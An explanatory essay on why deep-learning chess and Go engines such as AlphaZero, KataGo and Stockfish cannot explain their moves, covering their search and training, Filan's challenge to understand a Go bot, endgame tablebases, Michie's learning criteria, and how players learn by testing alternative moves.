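# The opacity of deep-learning chess and Go engines, and how people can learn from them

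## How a chess or Go engine chooses a move and what it shows the user

A chess or Go engine is a computer program that plays the game or analyses positions from it. Engines overtook people first in chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. No engine beat a top Go player until March 2016, when AlphaGo, from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat the Korean grandmaster Lee Sedol by four games to one.

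AlphaGo used deep neural networks, as do today's leading engines. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 successor, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess, and KataGo, which plays Go, are open-source programs that follow AlphaZero's design. Stockfish, also open-source, dominates the computer chess championships and works somewhat differently.

Players from beginners to world champions study with chess and Go engines. An engine shows them a preferred move, a number for how good the position is, and a line of play. It doesn't explain these the way a teacher would, largely because of how it arrives at them.

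### Policy and value

Everything starts from a neural network, a very long calculation whose constants, the weights, come out of training. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the paper that introduced AlphaZero, write the whole thing in one line:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position and θ the weights. The output p is the policy, which assigns a probability to every legal move before the program looks ahead. The output v is the value, the expected result on a scale where −1 is a loss, 0 is a draw and +1 is a win.

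*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) gives the dimensions of the chess version. The input is a stack of 8×8 grids that mark where each kind of piece stands, along with bookkeeping such as castling rights. It doesn't include king safety or pawn structure. Twenty layers process this input, each passing 16,384 numbers, called activations, to the next, and two small components at the end turn the last set into p and v. KataGo's input includes a little more information, such as how many liberties a group of stones has (the empty points next to it) and whether a ladder, a particular kind of forced capture, works (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*).

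### Search

A program could play the move with the highest policy value without searching. It would be much weaker than the full engine, because that move can be a mistake and nothing would check it.

An engine checks a move by searching ahead, which means trying the move, a reply, and a reply to that reply. Go players call this reading. AlphaZero and KataGo use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of positions, adding one at a time. Each pass (called a visit, playout or simulation, depending on the author) starts at the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position, and the engine includes the result in the average for every move on the path that led there.

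At each fork on the way down, the program takes the move with the highest score under this rule:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √ΣN / (1 + N(s,a))

- s is the position at the fork and a is a candidate move.
- Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions examined so far after a, from the point of view of the player choosing.
- P(s,a) is the policy's probability for a.
- N(s,a) is the number of visits a has had, and ΣN is the total over all the moves at that fork.
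- c is a constant that sets how much weight goes to exploring. Wu, who writes V where others write Q, uses 1.1.

So a move earns visits by having done well, or by having a high policy and few visits so far. Take c = 1.5 and a position with 100 visits, all of them on two moves. Move A is the obvious one, with a policy of 0.60. Its 80 visits average 0.50, on a scale where 0 is a certain loss and 1 a certain win. Move B has a policy of only 0.05, but its 20 visits average 0.58. The square root of 100 is 10, which gives:

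A: 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.60 × 10 / 81 = 0.611

B: 0.58 + 1.5 × 0.05 × 10 / 21 = 0.616

The next visit goes to B, the move to which the policy gave a very low probability. If the averages stayed fixed, B would get three visits in a row before A got another. B would overtake A somewhere past 420 total visits and have about 500 by visit 800. In a real search, the averages change because every visit adds a new evaluation. The search may not find a reply that refutes B until the 300th visit, and then B's Q falls and visits gradually shift back to A.

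When time is up, the engine usually plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average evaluation, because that average may come from only a few evaluations that happened to be too high.

Under this rule, an untried move with a policy of 0.0001 would start, in the position above, with a bonus of only 0.0015, and the other moves would need well over 400,000 visits before that bonus reached 0.1. So although search corrects the network's first impression, it mostly explores the moves the network already favors. Search also relies on the network's value at the end of every line, so a systematic mistake in that value, such as KataGo's over groups of stones that close into a ring, can persist even after extensive search.

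### The training loop

In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains where the network's weights come from. The network plays better with search than alone, so developers have the two together play a great many games against themselves, record the move chosen in each position and who won, and train the network to predict both. As the network improves, so does the search that uses it, and the next batch of games is better than the last. AlphaZero and KataGo both began this loop with random play.

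For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues state the training target as a quantity to make small:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² compares the value v with z, the actual result of the game. In π · log p, π is the set of probabilities that search gave the moves, based on their shares of the visits, and this term pulls the policy towards them. The remaining term keeps the weights from growing too large (its c is unrelated to the c in the search rule). In the example above, B would have about 62% of the visits after 800, roughly the number AlphaZero uses per move in self-play. Training would raise B's policy probability from 0.05 towards that figure, so the network would propose B next time without needing to search.

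A network can learn a move this way only if search sometimes tries it. During self-play, Wu therefore mixes random noise into the policy at the current position, with noise making up a quarter of the total, and guarantees a minimum number of visits to each move that search has tried at least once. Most of these moves are bad, so he removes the forced visits from the training data unless the move proves good.

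AlphaZero's network learns only from visit counts and game results. Its training data contains no human comments or labels such as "weak king", and nothing in the formula favours a network that stores its knowledge in a form people could follow. By contrast, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), the AlphaGo of 2016 first learned from databases of human games, and only its successor, AlphaGo Zero, relied entirely on self-play.

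The loop takes a lot of computing power. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's games, and the chess version became stronger than the 2016 version of Stockfish after four hours. Wu's main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. Contributors have since continued the work, and a new strong network appeared on KataGo's training site in March 2026.

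Wu made training more efficient partly by having the network predict more than the winner. A game of Go yields only one win or loss, so if the network lost because it misjudged one corner, the result does not show which corner. Wu had the network also predict the final difference in score and which player will own each point on the board at the end. Comparing the predicted owners with the actual ones shows which corner it misjudged. In his shorter test runs, training without these outputs took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. He added them to speed up training, but they are also much of what makes KataGo pleasant to study with.

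### How Stockfish differs

Until 2020 Stockfish had no neural network. Silver and colleagues describe how the 2016 version scored a position by adding up features that people had defined, such as material, mobility and king safety, each multiplied by a tuned weight. In August 2020 the developers announced an alternative in *Introducing NNUE evaluation*: a small network that works from basic inputs and runs efficiently on an ordinary processor. A typical chess move changes only a few of those inputs, so the program recomputes only part of the network each time. In version 16.1 the developers removed the handcrafted scoring altogether, so users can no longer see how much king safety, pawns and other features each contribute to the score. Older descriptions of Stockfish as the readable alternative to AlphaZero are out of date on this point.

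Stockfish also searches differently, using alpha-beta search instead of a policy and averages. Alpha-beta search assumes that each side picks its best continuation, passes the resulting value back up the tree, and skips any branch that a better option elsewhere has already made irrelevant. Skipping those branches is safe, but Stockfish also takes riskier shortcuts. According to its FAQ, it discards more than 90% of moves and reconsiders them only when it searches deeper, which is why it can miss a short checkmate that a naive program would find.

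In exchange, Stockfish gains speed. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for the 2016 version of Stockfish. By Stockfish's own figures for version 18, the current generation can exceed 500 million on the highest-end hardware. The two traditions now overlap. Stockfish's developers trained the version 19 network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a strong Leela network, so Stockfish's evaluations now draw indirectly on Leela's.

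### What appears on the screen

The user sees little of this process. In Go, the main number shown is the win rate, which is the value after search, written as a percentage. In chess, AlphaZero's value counts a draw as half a win, so 50% can mean an even endgame that is likely to be drawn or a wild position that either side might win. Leela's developers addressed this in July 2019. According to LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), every network since then predicts wins, draws and losses separately.

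Chess players are more used to centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. An evaluation of +1.00 once meant an advantage worth one extra pawn. Because the neural network's evaluation is much less tied to material, Stockfish's developers redefined the unit, and +1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning. Nearly all the other games from such positions are draws. At 0.00, a draw is almost certain.

These odds apply when Stockfish plays itself, so two club players should not expect them. A user of the chess site Lichess raised the mismatch in a forum post, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, and reproduced the site's formula for converting centipawns into a winning percentage. The formula gives about 59% for +1.00, while Stockfish's curve implies an expected score of around 75%. Both percentages come from the same engine evaluation, but a learner who sees only one could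 easily mistake it for a fact about the position.

KataGo also reports the score in points, which depends on how the game compensates one side. Black moves first in Go, so White receives extra points called komi, typically 7.5. The half point prevents ties. In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and places two or more stones before White's first move, and White receives little or no komi. The Go teacher Nate Morse estimated in a 2026 interview with the game designer Frank Lantz that two stones are worth roughly 18 points at the start.

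Morse says the point estimate made KataGo more useful for study than any earlier engine. People judge a game by counting points, and nobody can compute a win rate in their head. The win rate also hides the size of a lead. A player who is half a point ahead with no points left to win has a win rate of nearly 100%, and so does a player who is thirty points ahead. An engine that maximises only the win rate will therefore give points away once it is winning. Lantz came to understand AlphaGo's slack-looking moves against Lee in this way. KataGo uses the score in choosing its moves, and Morse says it no longer gives points away like this.

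The engine also shows an ownership map along with the score. The map gives each point on the board a number between −1 and 1 that predicts who will hold it at the end of the game, and the software usually draws these numbers as shading. A user can quickly see which stones the network predicts are dead and which areas are still open. The map is the closest thing on the screen to an explanation because it shows where on the board the judgment applies, but it does not show why a group is dead.

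KataGo also returns figures for each candidate move. A software library documented in Docs.rs' *katago-analysis 0.1.2* gives access to the visits, the win rate, and the score lead with its spread. Comparing the visits with the policy shows whether the policy already favored the engine's choice or search found it, as with move B.

The engine also shows a principal variation, the sequence of moves it rates best for both sides. This line can run to a dozen moves or more and looks authoritative throughout. In a tree search, though, each move passes on only part of the visits it received, so the last moves of a long line may rest on only a few evaluations. The line also leaves out weaker moves, so it does not show a learner why the opponent's obvious reply would fail.

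Some websites add their own labels to moves, such as "blunder" or "brilliant". Stockfish's developers state in their FAQ that the engine provides evaluations and the move it rates highest, but no annotations.

### Move 37

The best-known example of a strong move without an explanation is AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game of its match against Lee. It was a shoulder hit on the fifth line, a stone placed diagonally above one of Lee's to press it towards the edge. Players routinely made such moves on the fourth line, but the conventional view was that on the fifth they gave the opponent too much secure territory along the side in return for vague influence over the centre. Lantz recalls that the move shocked people. AlphaGo went on to win the game.

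AlphaGo could not explain why the trade-off was a good one in that position. Its move probabilities, visit counts, win rate and line of expected play indicated only that the move worked. Human commentators had to work out whether the benefit lay in the centre, in a weak group elsewhere or in a fight forty moves later.

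## What is opaque about an engine, and what understanding it would mean

An engine is opaque, in the sense used here, when a person cannot grasp the steps or considerations that led to its correct output. This can happen even with full access to the engine. DeepMind's engineers had every file behind move 37 and could rerun the whole calculation, but they still could not have told Lee why the move was good. Opacity depends on the person as well as the program, since a line of play that a professional follows at a glance may mean nothing to a beginner.

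A user of KataGo can set up any position, read the policy, follow the search and look at the ownership map without playing a single game. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017), a post on a university blog, therefore goes too far in maintaining that whatever AlphaGo Zero learned from three days of self-play is entirely implicit, and that people can extract it only by playing against the machine. How well a user can interpret each of KataGo's outputs depends on which part of the engine it comes from.

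### Code, search tree and judgement

An engine's code is the easy part to understand, since the leading engines are open-source. Anyone with a calculator can apply the search rule and say exactly why the next visit went to move B in the earlier example.

People can also read the weights, in the sense that a file lists them as numbers, and in principle someone could use them to evaluate a position by hand. For AlphaZero's chess network, that would mean calculating more than 300,000 activations. The person would have confirmed the engine's evaluation without understanding the position any better.

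The search tree contains things that players understand: positions, moves, and an estimate of who stands better. But it is too large to read in full. At AlphaZero's speed in chess, a minute of search covers 4.8 million positions, and a reader who spent one second on each would need 55 days without sleep. A small part of the tree is often enough to explain a choice, though. If the engine rejects a natural-looking move because the reply wins a knight, one branch shows this, and most players would accept that branch as the reason.

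But every branch of the search ends somewhere, and the network evaluates the position there as a number. Suppose a player follows the engine's line for nine moves, reaches a quiet position and finds that the network gives White 0.58. The averages higher up in the tree came from evaluations of later positions, which the player could examine. The 0.58 comes only from the network's calculation, and the network's training didn't require it to produce reasons.

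Go players can learn more easily from an engine's search tree than from its judgement of the board. Park (2022), in *How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable*, quotes two writers on the game, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, who find an engine's output most useful when a person could have thought of the idea but missed a key move later in the sequence, because the tree then contains the explanation. More often, they say, the engine chooses a move by its superior judgement of the whole board, which is hard to put in human terms.

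### Filan's challenge

In *Challenge* (2021), Daniel Filan challenged readers of the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, to know everything that the best Go bot, then KataGo, knows about Go. He was motivated by the fact that, on some views, people need to understand what neural networks compute before anyone builds much more powerful ones, and a Go engine offers a concrete place to start. A Go engine also plans ahead, so identifying visual detectors in its network would not be enough to understand it.

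Filan required the bot to be the current best or statistically hard to tell from it, so understanding had to keep pace with progress. He also offered a "silver medal" for understanding any bot that held the title at some point from then on. Contestants could build their own, more readable bot, as long as it was the best. A successful contestant should be able to predict how the bot would respond to an unfamiliar strategy without testing it, and to write a new program that played just like the bot without copying its parameters.

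Most of the replies were sceptical. One commenter thought that much of a bot's "knowledge" might be a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board, with weights that happen to predict winning and that nobody could compress. In symbols:

value = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₀₀₀₀f₂₀₀₀₀

Suppose, for example, that the network prefers move A to move B by 0.04, with 11,000 features favouring A and 9,000 favouring B, each by 0.00002. The surplus of 2,000 features makes up the whole gap. A commentator who named ten of the features favouring A would account for 0.0002 of it, or half a percent. Even if all ten were true and relevant, they would not explain why the network preferred A, and only the full list of features would be a complete answer.

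Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks work like this, and later researchers have found some familiar concepts in the activations. The example still shows that some of an engine's evaluations might have no explanation a person can hold in mind, however good the tools.

Richard Ngo, another respondent, objected to the word "know". He thought Filan had stretched it until it was no longer well defined, and compared the task to converting an athlete's instincts into propositions. He suspected that anyone who tried would be reviving the old programme of writing intelligence out as explicit rules. Filan accepted that the propositions would have to cover the instincts, but thought they could look like "it's a good idea to do x in case y". He would be surprised if the job took fewer than ten person-years.

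Ngo proposed that to know something is to have a mental model that corresponds fairly well to reality and from which that knowledge can be extracted fairly easily. This definition depends on what counts as "fairly easily". In the earlier example, the engine's policy ranked move A higher and only a longer search brought B to the top, so it is unclear whether the engine knew that B was better. A commenter called ESRogs imagined an extreme case, a bot whose whole method is to train for a million years and then play. Filan answered that a bot might know different things at different times, so the job would be to find out what it always knows and to have a quick way of finding out what it knows at a given moment. That seems sensible, though it replaces a single body of knowledge with a different one for every position and search time.

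Another criticism concerned the learner. One commenter proposed a function R(m, l, e) for how good an explanation e of a model m is for a learner l. One could then look for the single explanation with the highest average R over all learners, or for the best explanation for each learner. The commenter expected the single explanation to be approximately impossible for a strong Go bot, because efficient explanations use what the learner already knows. A club player who hears "White's corner group has only one eye" understands that the group is in danger of capture. A beginner first needs to hear that a surrounded group is safe if it has two separate enclosed empty points, called eyes, and someone who doesn't know Go at all needs the rules.

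### Four tests of understanding

Filan later said that he really wanted someone to come up with a satisfactory definition of success. The discussion contains at least four candidates, which are less closely linked than one might expect: predicting the engine's moves, playing as well as it does, stating its principles, and answering questions about it with a computer's help.

Prediction is the easiest to score. One commenter suggested the Brier score, which for a single position is

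B = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability that the student gave to move i, and oᵢ is 1 for the move the engine played and 0 for every other. Zero is perfect. A student who gave 0.7 to one move and 0.3 to another would score 0.18 if the engine played the favourite and 0.98 if it played the alternative. The student may not run a second copy of the engine, or trace through the code, which would make the test trivial.

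This is a harder standard than playing well. The commenter compared it to copying Michael Jordan's every move rather than matching his statistics. Some of what the student would have to learn would also be accidents of training. Donald Hobson imagined a second team that trains a program like AlphaGo with a different random seed and slightly different settings, and gets one that plays about as well but makes different moves in many situations. "You can't rederive from first principles what was never derived from first principles," Hobson wrote in reply to Filan. Where two equally strong engines disagree, memorizing one engine's choice may add nothing to a person's understanding of Go. Filan said he would also be happy with an inexact description of the bot's responses, as long as it captured the relevant details.

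Playing as well as the engine seems closer to what a student wants. Filan imagined that someone who fully understood a bot would also play as well as it does, except that the bot can do more computation than a person. That is a large exception, because a player could share all of KataGo's judgements about shape and still lose by misreading a ladder. Filan also pointed out that someone could plausibly play an even game against a bot without knowing everything it knows. Similarly, two grandmasters with the same rating often have quite different ideas about chess.

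Textbooks give players stated principles, but these are imprecise. One commenter used the example of the ponnuki, the diamond of four stones left after they capture a single stone in the middle. Part of KataGo's network plausibly represents something like "White has a ponnuki here, and no nearby black group cancels its influence". A person can learn that a ponnuki is valuable and that certain neighbouring stones make it less so, but to say how valuable it is in each position, they might have to do roughly the same calculation as the network.

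The same commenter guessed, without much confidence, that Go engines might be easier to learn from than chess engines, because more of a chess engine's superiority lies in tactics. "This sort of shape is better than everyone thought" is easier to use in the next game than a tactic that works ten moves deep in one position. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, by contrast, find whole-board judgement the hardest thing to explain. Both may be right, because a lesson about shape is useful in more positions than a tactical refutation but harder to follow, since it comes without a proof.

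The most lenient of the four proposals came from a commenter called Nisan, who doubted that anyone could hold all of a good bot's knowledge at once. A person might instead know it in a "lazy" sense, by having a question-answering system that correctly explains any game, move, position or principle as the bot understands it. Adam Shimi added that the user must still know what to ask, and that this may be what a Go professional would contribute. Someone else said the answers would have to be comprehensible for nearly every decision the bot makes, and consistent across decisions. Consistency matters because it is easy to produce a plausible reason for any single move. If a commentator praises a move for its influence over the centre, then criticises the same kind of move in the next game for giving up territory, they should explain the difference to the student.

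Nisan also suggested a compromise, a one-year training course that would teach professionals the bot's principles and heuristics. The course could leave out whatever in the network isn't knowledge and explain the rest in concepts people already have. Nobody in the thread had a way to build such a course, but a researcher could test one by comparing the professionals' play before and after.

### Endgame tablebases

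Opacity isn't limited to neural networks. One of the commenters gave the example of a chess tablebase, a database of every possible position with some small set of pieces, along with the result of perfect play from each. Tablebases now cover every ending with seven pieces or fewer, counting the kings.

The method is simple enough to describe completely. The program lists all the positions and marks each checkmate as lost in zero moves for the side to play. It then works backwards. If the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, the position is won. If every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, it is lost. With d(s) for the number of moves by either side until mate from position s, and s′ for a position one move later:

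- in a won position, d(s) = 1 + the smallest d(s′) among the moves that keep the win;
- in a lost position, d(s) = 1 + the largest d(s′) among all the moves.

The program repeats this until nothing changes, and whatever remains unmarked is a draw.

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, as Park reports, call a game strongly solved when people know the perfect result of every legal position and can demonstrate the moves that lead to it. A correct tablebase does this for its ending. Go is far from strongly solved. The two writers point out that a network with perfect knowledge would show only win rates of 0%, 50% and 100%. (With a komi of 7.5, it would show only 0% and 100%.) So when KataGo shows 58%, the figure partly measures what the engine has not worked out.

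A tablebase has no such uncertainty. It contains no weights or learned judgement, and a student can follow the program that built it in an afternoon. Yet its moves come with no more explanation than AlphaGo's did. The student can look up that a position is won in 41 moves and which move keeps to that schedule, but not what the move is for, or whether a plan that takes 44 moves would be far easier for a person to carry out. A tablebase does perfectly on Nisan's lazy test when the questions are "who wins?" and "what is the best move?", but it fails when someone asks for the reasons behind those answers.

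Tablebases also suggest that an opaque model may not give understanding even when it is known to match what it describes. People who distrust a model in medicine or economics often have two complaints at once: they can't follow the model, and they lack evidence that it matches the part of the world it is supposed to describe. Games separate these complaints fairly cleanly, because the rules settle what counts as checkmate, and a tablebase's verdict follows from the rules by steps that anyone can check. If missing evidence were the only obstacle, players should understand an ending once they have its tablebase. They don't, at least not straight away, and in the 1980s a group of researchers set out to see how far an expert could get with a tablebase.

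### Two bishops against a knight

Donald Michie, an early British researcher in machine learning, was central to this work. In the usual account of the field, a program learns if its information becomes more accurate or more plentiful, or if it can deliver that information faster or with fewer resources. Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, added the aim that the information should be intelligible to its user. His subtitle mentions a "human window", and chess endings illustrate what could fall outside one. A person can't memorise a hundred million answers or search a million positions a minute, but can use a modest stock of rules with a modest amount of working out.

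For a trial Michie wanted an ending that was beyond existing human knowledge but already solved by computer. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist, had built a database for king and two bishops against king and knight, which overturned the accepted verdict on that ending. Michie and Bratko (1987), in *Ideas on Knowledge Synthesis Stemming from the KBBKN Endgame*, took it as a source of ideas for getting machines to construct knowledge that people could use. (The letters in the title stand for the pieces, with N for knight.)

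John Roycroft, whom Michie's group considered the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied the ending, and the researchers later tested his play. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, a report to the US Army Research Institute, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) write that he was unable to master the entire domain but had achieved "at least partial mastery". Roycroft is one person, and a very unusual one, so his result is weak evidence of what an ordinary player would gain. It does show that a source that gives no reasons can teach an expert something, though its perfect information didn't make him a perfect player.

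The group then moved to an ending that they thought even less accessible, two bishops against a queen, with about a hundred million positions after allowing for symmetry. They took one of the longest winning lines from the database and asked thirteen grandmasters to divide it into phases of play. This was a shrewd request, because dividing a line into phases requires saying what each stretch achieves, and the database leaves that out. Three grandmasters replied, and all three asked that nobody make public use of their comments. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the others were awed by the complexity of the problem, though they may also have been busy.

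In the same report, Michie and Hayes-Michie thought experts were mostly wrong to be confident that they could state the rules they follow. The more complex the skill, the larger the share of it that is intuitive and inaccessible even to the expert. A master teaches an apprentice mainly through well-chosen examples in a careful order. If so, a Go professional who calls a move "heavy" can't fully explain her judgement any more than an engine can. Her advantage over the engine is that she shares the student's vocabulary, can answer a follow-up question, and knows which example to show next.

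Later authors did write a good deal of explanatory prose with the help of such databases. The English grandmaster John Nunn published three books between 1992 and 1995 that analyse more than twenty endings with Thompson's data, and he expected authors to go on explaining endgames in more human-friendly terms. In each case a strong player supplied the ideas and used the database to check them.

### Michie's criterion

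In 1988 Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning that are more precise than "partial mastery". Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues describe them in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also express what it has learned in symbolic form, such as written rules. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach its hypothesis to a human, who then performs better than a human who has studied only the training data.

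Stephen Muggleton had written algorithms for Michie's endgame project. He and his co-authors turned the criterion into quantities that an experiment can estimate. Let S be a population of people, E a set of examples, and M(E) the rules that a program has learned from E.

- C(S, E) is the average accuracy with which people from S classify new cases after briefly studying the examples.
- C(S, M(E)) is their average accuracy after briefly studying the program's rules instead, without looking at them again.

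The program passes if C(S, M(E)) is greater than C(S, E). The idea came from school reading tests, in which a child reads a passage and answers questions about it. One test item defines a relation p in terms of another relation, p1. Given that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, the reader must decide whether p holds between John and Harry. The question is easy once the reader sees that p1 means "parent" and p means "grandparent".

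Muggleton and colleagues found that people's comprehension depended on both the complexity of the rules and whether they contained such anonymous symbols. In a further experiment, participants could not learn a relational concept from examples but applied it correctly once they had the program's definition. So people can easily use some concepts that they struggle to discover. The definitions were short logical rules, very different from the contents of a Go network, and nobody knows how much of an engine's superiority consists of concepts of this kind. Human players could in principle learn such concepts quite easily, but not knowledge in the form of 20,000 tiny weights.

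By these standards, AlphaZero and KataGo easily meet the weak criterion but fail the strong one, since neither outputs rules. Read literally, the standards also deny them the ultra-strong grade, which includes the strong one. The comparison that the ultra-strong grade requires is still useful for testing any method that adds explanations to an engine. A researcher could give one group of players the engine's games and another group the explanations, then test both on new positions. If, in an invented example, the first group chose the better move 58% of the time and the second 66%, the explanations would have raised accuracy by eight percentage points for players of that level. Without the first group, the experiment would show only that people improve when they study. Similarly, a player's gain of two ranks after a year with KataGo doesn't by itself show that the engine or any explanations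 helped.

The criterion measures transfer, a learner's improvement on new positions, but not faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the engine's choice. A coach who tells beginners to stay off the second line in the opening will probably raise their scores, even if the engine whose games inspired the advice computes nothing like that rule. The difference matters a great deal to Filan, who wanted to know what is going on in the network, though perhaps not much to a student who only wants to win more games.

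### Abduction and explanation in Go

The philosopher Woosuk Park looks for something like human reasoning in the design of the engine itself. He starts with abduction, a notion that goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, and inference to the best explanation. Philosophers dispute whether these are really different. Park sides with those who separate them by function, holding that abduction generates hypotheses and inference to the best explanation judges which of the available ones is best.

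The 2016 version of AlphaGo had a policy network, which suggested moves, and a value network, which assessed positions. Park proposes that the policy network works like abduction and the value network like inference to the best explanation. People could then make some sense of the engine's decisions by seeing which network did what. AlphaGo Zero merged the two networks, which seemed to make the engine less explainable just when AlphaGo had made explainability a widely discussed subject. Park calls this an apparent paradox and resolves it by pointing out that a merged network can still do both jobs, so abduction did not disappear along with the separate policy network.

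Park doesn't drop the suspicion entirely. In DeepMind's comparison, merging the networks reduced the error of the value estimates and added around 600 points to AlphaGo's Elo rating, a difference at which the stronger side should score about 97%. It also made the network's move predictions slightly less accurate. Park interprets this drop in accuracy as a loss of abductive ability, which he equates with a loss of explainability, and he recommends that researchers consider separating the networks again.

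That step is hard to accept, because accuracy in predicting moves measures how often the network's guess matches the recorded move, and a network can guess right without anyone being able to say why. The merged network still gives p and v as separate outputs, so the user of a modern engine sees the same division of labour as before. Park admits that nobody has proved the older AlphaGo more explainable than its successors.

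An example he takes from his earlier work with colleagues suggests that it wasn't. In a position from AlphaGo's match with the professional Fan Hui, the policy network gave 60% to one move, 35% to an invasion of the bottom right corner, and less than 1% to any other move. The value network rated the invasion highest, at 54, and rated the first move very low. Park and his colleagues explain well why the first move is attractive. It secures ample territory and threatens to capture two white stones in a ladder, so White has to answer and Black keeps the initiative. These are reasons in the full sense, but they came from people who play Go, while the networks produced only conflicting ratings.

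The distinction between generating and evaluating helps sort out what a puzzled student is asking. "Why would anyone think of that move?" is about the policy, and a teacher might answer it by showing similar positions in which the move is common. "Why is it better than mine?" is about the value and the search, and answering it requires comparing what follows from each move. The word "explanation" fits less well, because the value network forecasts who will win and doesn't explain anything observed on the board. A detective, by contrast, infers that the butler did it because that would explain the footprints.

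Another of Park's ideas better fits a person studying with an engine. He treats each move in a game of Go as an enthymeme, an argument with some of its premises left unstated. The move is the conclusion, and the opponent has to work out what would justify it. After a game between two people, the loser can ask the winner for the missing premises, but a student working with an engine must fill them in alone. Several sets of premises may justify the same move, as with move 37. A commentator who thinks the point of that move was the centre can check this only by trying a different move on the engine, or a slightly different position, in which the centre matters less.

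## How players find reasons by testing alternative moves

A student can do much of the work of finding reasons without looking inside the network. An engine will evaluate any move in any position, including moves it would never choose and positions that never came up in a game. The student can therefore ask why the engine rates its move above a particular alternative (a contrastive question) or what it would choose if the position were different (a counterfactual question). The engine returns only numbers and moves, and the student has to work out a reason from them.

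### A teacher who does not speak

In *Advancing Human Understanding with Deep Learning Go AI Engines* (2022), the mathematician Attila Egri-Nagy and the professional Go player Antti Törmänen compare the engine to a teacher who does not speak and can only point and gesture. They name three conditions for learning from a teacher: the teacher knows more than the student, the teacher can explain, and the student can comprehend. A Go engine meets the first condition but not the second, so the student has to make up for this by creating situations in which learning is possible. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen suspect that it would be easier for engineers to teach an engine to spot what a student has misunderstood, as a good human teacher does, than to teach it to explain.

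The proposal borrows from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by making conjectures and trying to refute them. In this proposal, a Go player's plan is the conjecture. A plan such as "I'll chase the group on the left to build up the centre" gives meaning to a whole series of moves, and replies from the opponent or the engine can show that it fails. Players should therefore start a review by forming hypotheses about why they lost, whether their plan was mistaken, and whether another move they considered would have done better, before they look at the engine's output.

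Players can't just memorise the engine's moves instead of finding reasons for them, because Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. In *The Game Is Not over Yet*, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020) argue that people's chances of catching up with engines depend on how far Go knowledge can be compressed into ideas that fit in a human mind. They ask players to use what engines show to find new narratives for winning plans, "no matter whether these plans are present in the AIs or not". These narratives are meant only to help people in their own games, not to describe faithfully how the engine chooses its moves.

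### A worked example

Suppose it is Black's turn early in a game of Go. White could cut Black's lower-left position in two, but Black would like to play on the right side, which is still open. The scores in this example are illustrative, not real KataGo output, and give Black's lead in points.

Before turning on the engine, the student writes down a move, a reason for it and an estimate of the score. For example, the student might choose the right side because it is the largest open area and the lower left looks settled, and estimate that Black is about 3 points ahead. Egri-Nagy (2019), in *My learning method*, calls this the critical step in his reviews because it gives him something to compare with the engine's advice. In *How should we learn from the AI?*, Törmänen (writing as antti, 2020) also predicts the turning points of the game and the shape of the win-rate graph. When the engine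 shows him something he really didn't expect, he tries to find out why his prediction was wrong. He suspects that players who skip the prediction miss many of these surprises and may just memorise the engine's sequences.

The engine recommends a plain connection that prevents the cut, and estimates that Black would then lead by 2.0 points. It estimates that Black would trail by 7.0 after the student's move. The student judged the overall score well but missed something worth nine points.

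To find out what, the student plays the rejected move on the right side and lets the engine answer. White cuts at once. In the principal variation Black gives up three stones, and the score stays at −7.0. This shows how White punishes the move, but not why Black doesn't capture the cutting stone. The engine's line doesn't include an attempt to capture it, so the student has to play one out by hand.

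Black would need a ladder to capture the stone. Facebook AI (2019) describes a ladder as a long formation that stretches diagonally across the board, and following one can mean looking 30 or more moves ahead. Each Black move leaves the fleeing stones with a single liberty, White extends, and the chase zigzags on until White runs out of room at the edge. In this position, however, a White stone in the upper right stands in the way. The fleeing stones reach it and escape, leaving Black's stones full of weaknesses, and the score falls to −40.0. (The choice of engine matters here, since Facebook's ELF OpenGo never fully mastered ladders.)

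Chess players can do the same. A commenter on Ashe's *how go players disempower themselves to ai* (2026) describes a chess game whose rules allowed players to use Stockfish. Whenever it recommended a move, the commenter tried other moves to see whether they were good, and why.

Next, the student returns to the original position and has Black pass. The engine's top move for White is the cut, which gives −16.0. If White takes the right side instead, the score is −10.0. So the cut is White's main threat and is worth more than the big open area. The student can also play the connection and then have White pass. The engine then takes the right side for Black, at +14.0, which suggests that the connection stopped a threat but didn't make one.

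The engine's own line can also include a move elsewhere that is effectively a pass in the area being studied. A reader who replied to Törmänen's post noticed that KataGo often plays a move, has the opponent play elsewhere, and then plays again in the same area. The reader uses the engine to test what happens if the opponent answers locally instead. Chess doesn't allow passing, but a student can set up the same position with the other side to move, as long as neither side is in check. The result can mislead in endings where having to move is a disadvantage.

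The student now suspects the White stone in the upper right. To test this, the student moves it to a nearby point off the ladder's path and evaluates both moves again. Moving a stone changes every score a little, so the useful quantity is the difference between the two moves:

D = S(connection) − S(right side)

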